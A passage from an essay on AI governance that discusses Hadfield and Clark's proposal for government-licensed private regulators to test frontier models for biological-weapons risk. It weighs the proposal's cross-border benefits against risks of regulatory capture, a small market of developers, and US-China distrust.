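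### Private regulators with several licences

Testers could also work across borders without their governments agreeing on one standard. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Hadfield is a law professor who also worked on the 2019 paper with Askell, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be among the customers. Their example is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make biological weapons:

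1. The government announces when it will license testing companies, and a date by which frontier developers must have hired one.
2. An expert group judges the applicants against a goal, such as high confidence that attackers cannot get significant help from a model.
3. Each developer, whether its models are open or closed, chooses a licensed company and pays for its services.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

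A testing company could hold licences from several governments and adapt its service to each. A government could copy other countries' criteria, or set its own and perhaps pay more for non-standard tests. It could also accept a test by a company licensed elsewhere. If 80% of the required work were the same in three countries, a developer selling in all of them would pay for 1.4 full sets of tests, rather than the three that separate national regulators would have required.

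Letting developers choose and pay their own regulators is an obvious weakness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Hadfield and Clark answer that licensed regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because the government would set the outcome they must all achieve. This is convincing when officials can count outcomes, as they can with car accidents. But biological attacks are so rare that a lax regulator could keep its licence for years before anyone noticed, so the scheme would rely heavily on the expert group's judgement.

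Hadfield and Clark want a market large enough to support several competing regulators, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers. A testing company with three clients might hesitate to fail one of them. Governments could reduce this pressure by assigning testers to developers, but that would remove some of the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

Hadfield and Clark think the claim that China will not regulate AI is a caricature, and that Chinese and Western approaches have more in common than most people assume. But they write that Chinese law requires private companies to maintain a Communist Party organisation, which lets the state see their work. An American agency would therefore have trouble trusting a tester based in China, and Beijing would probably object to an American company examining China's best models.

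A Chinese developer might still hire a tester that holds American and European licences but is based in a third country, such as Singapore. The developer could then prove its model safe without any agreement between the United States and China, which the proposal to certify whole countries would not allow. Such a scheme would appeal mainly to developers that want paying customers abroad.
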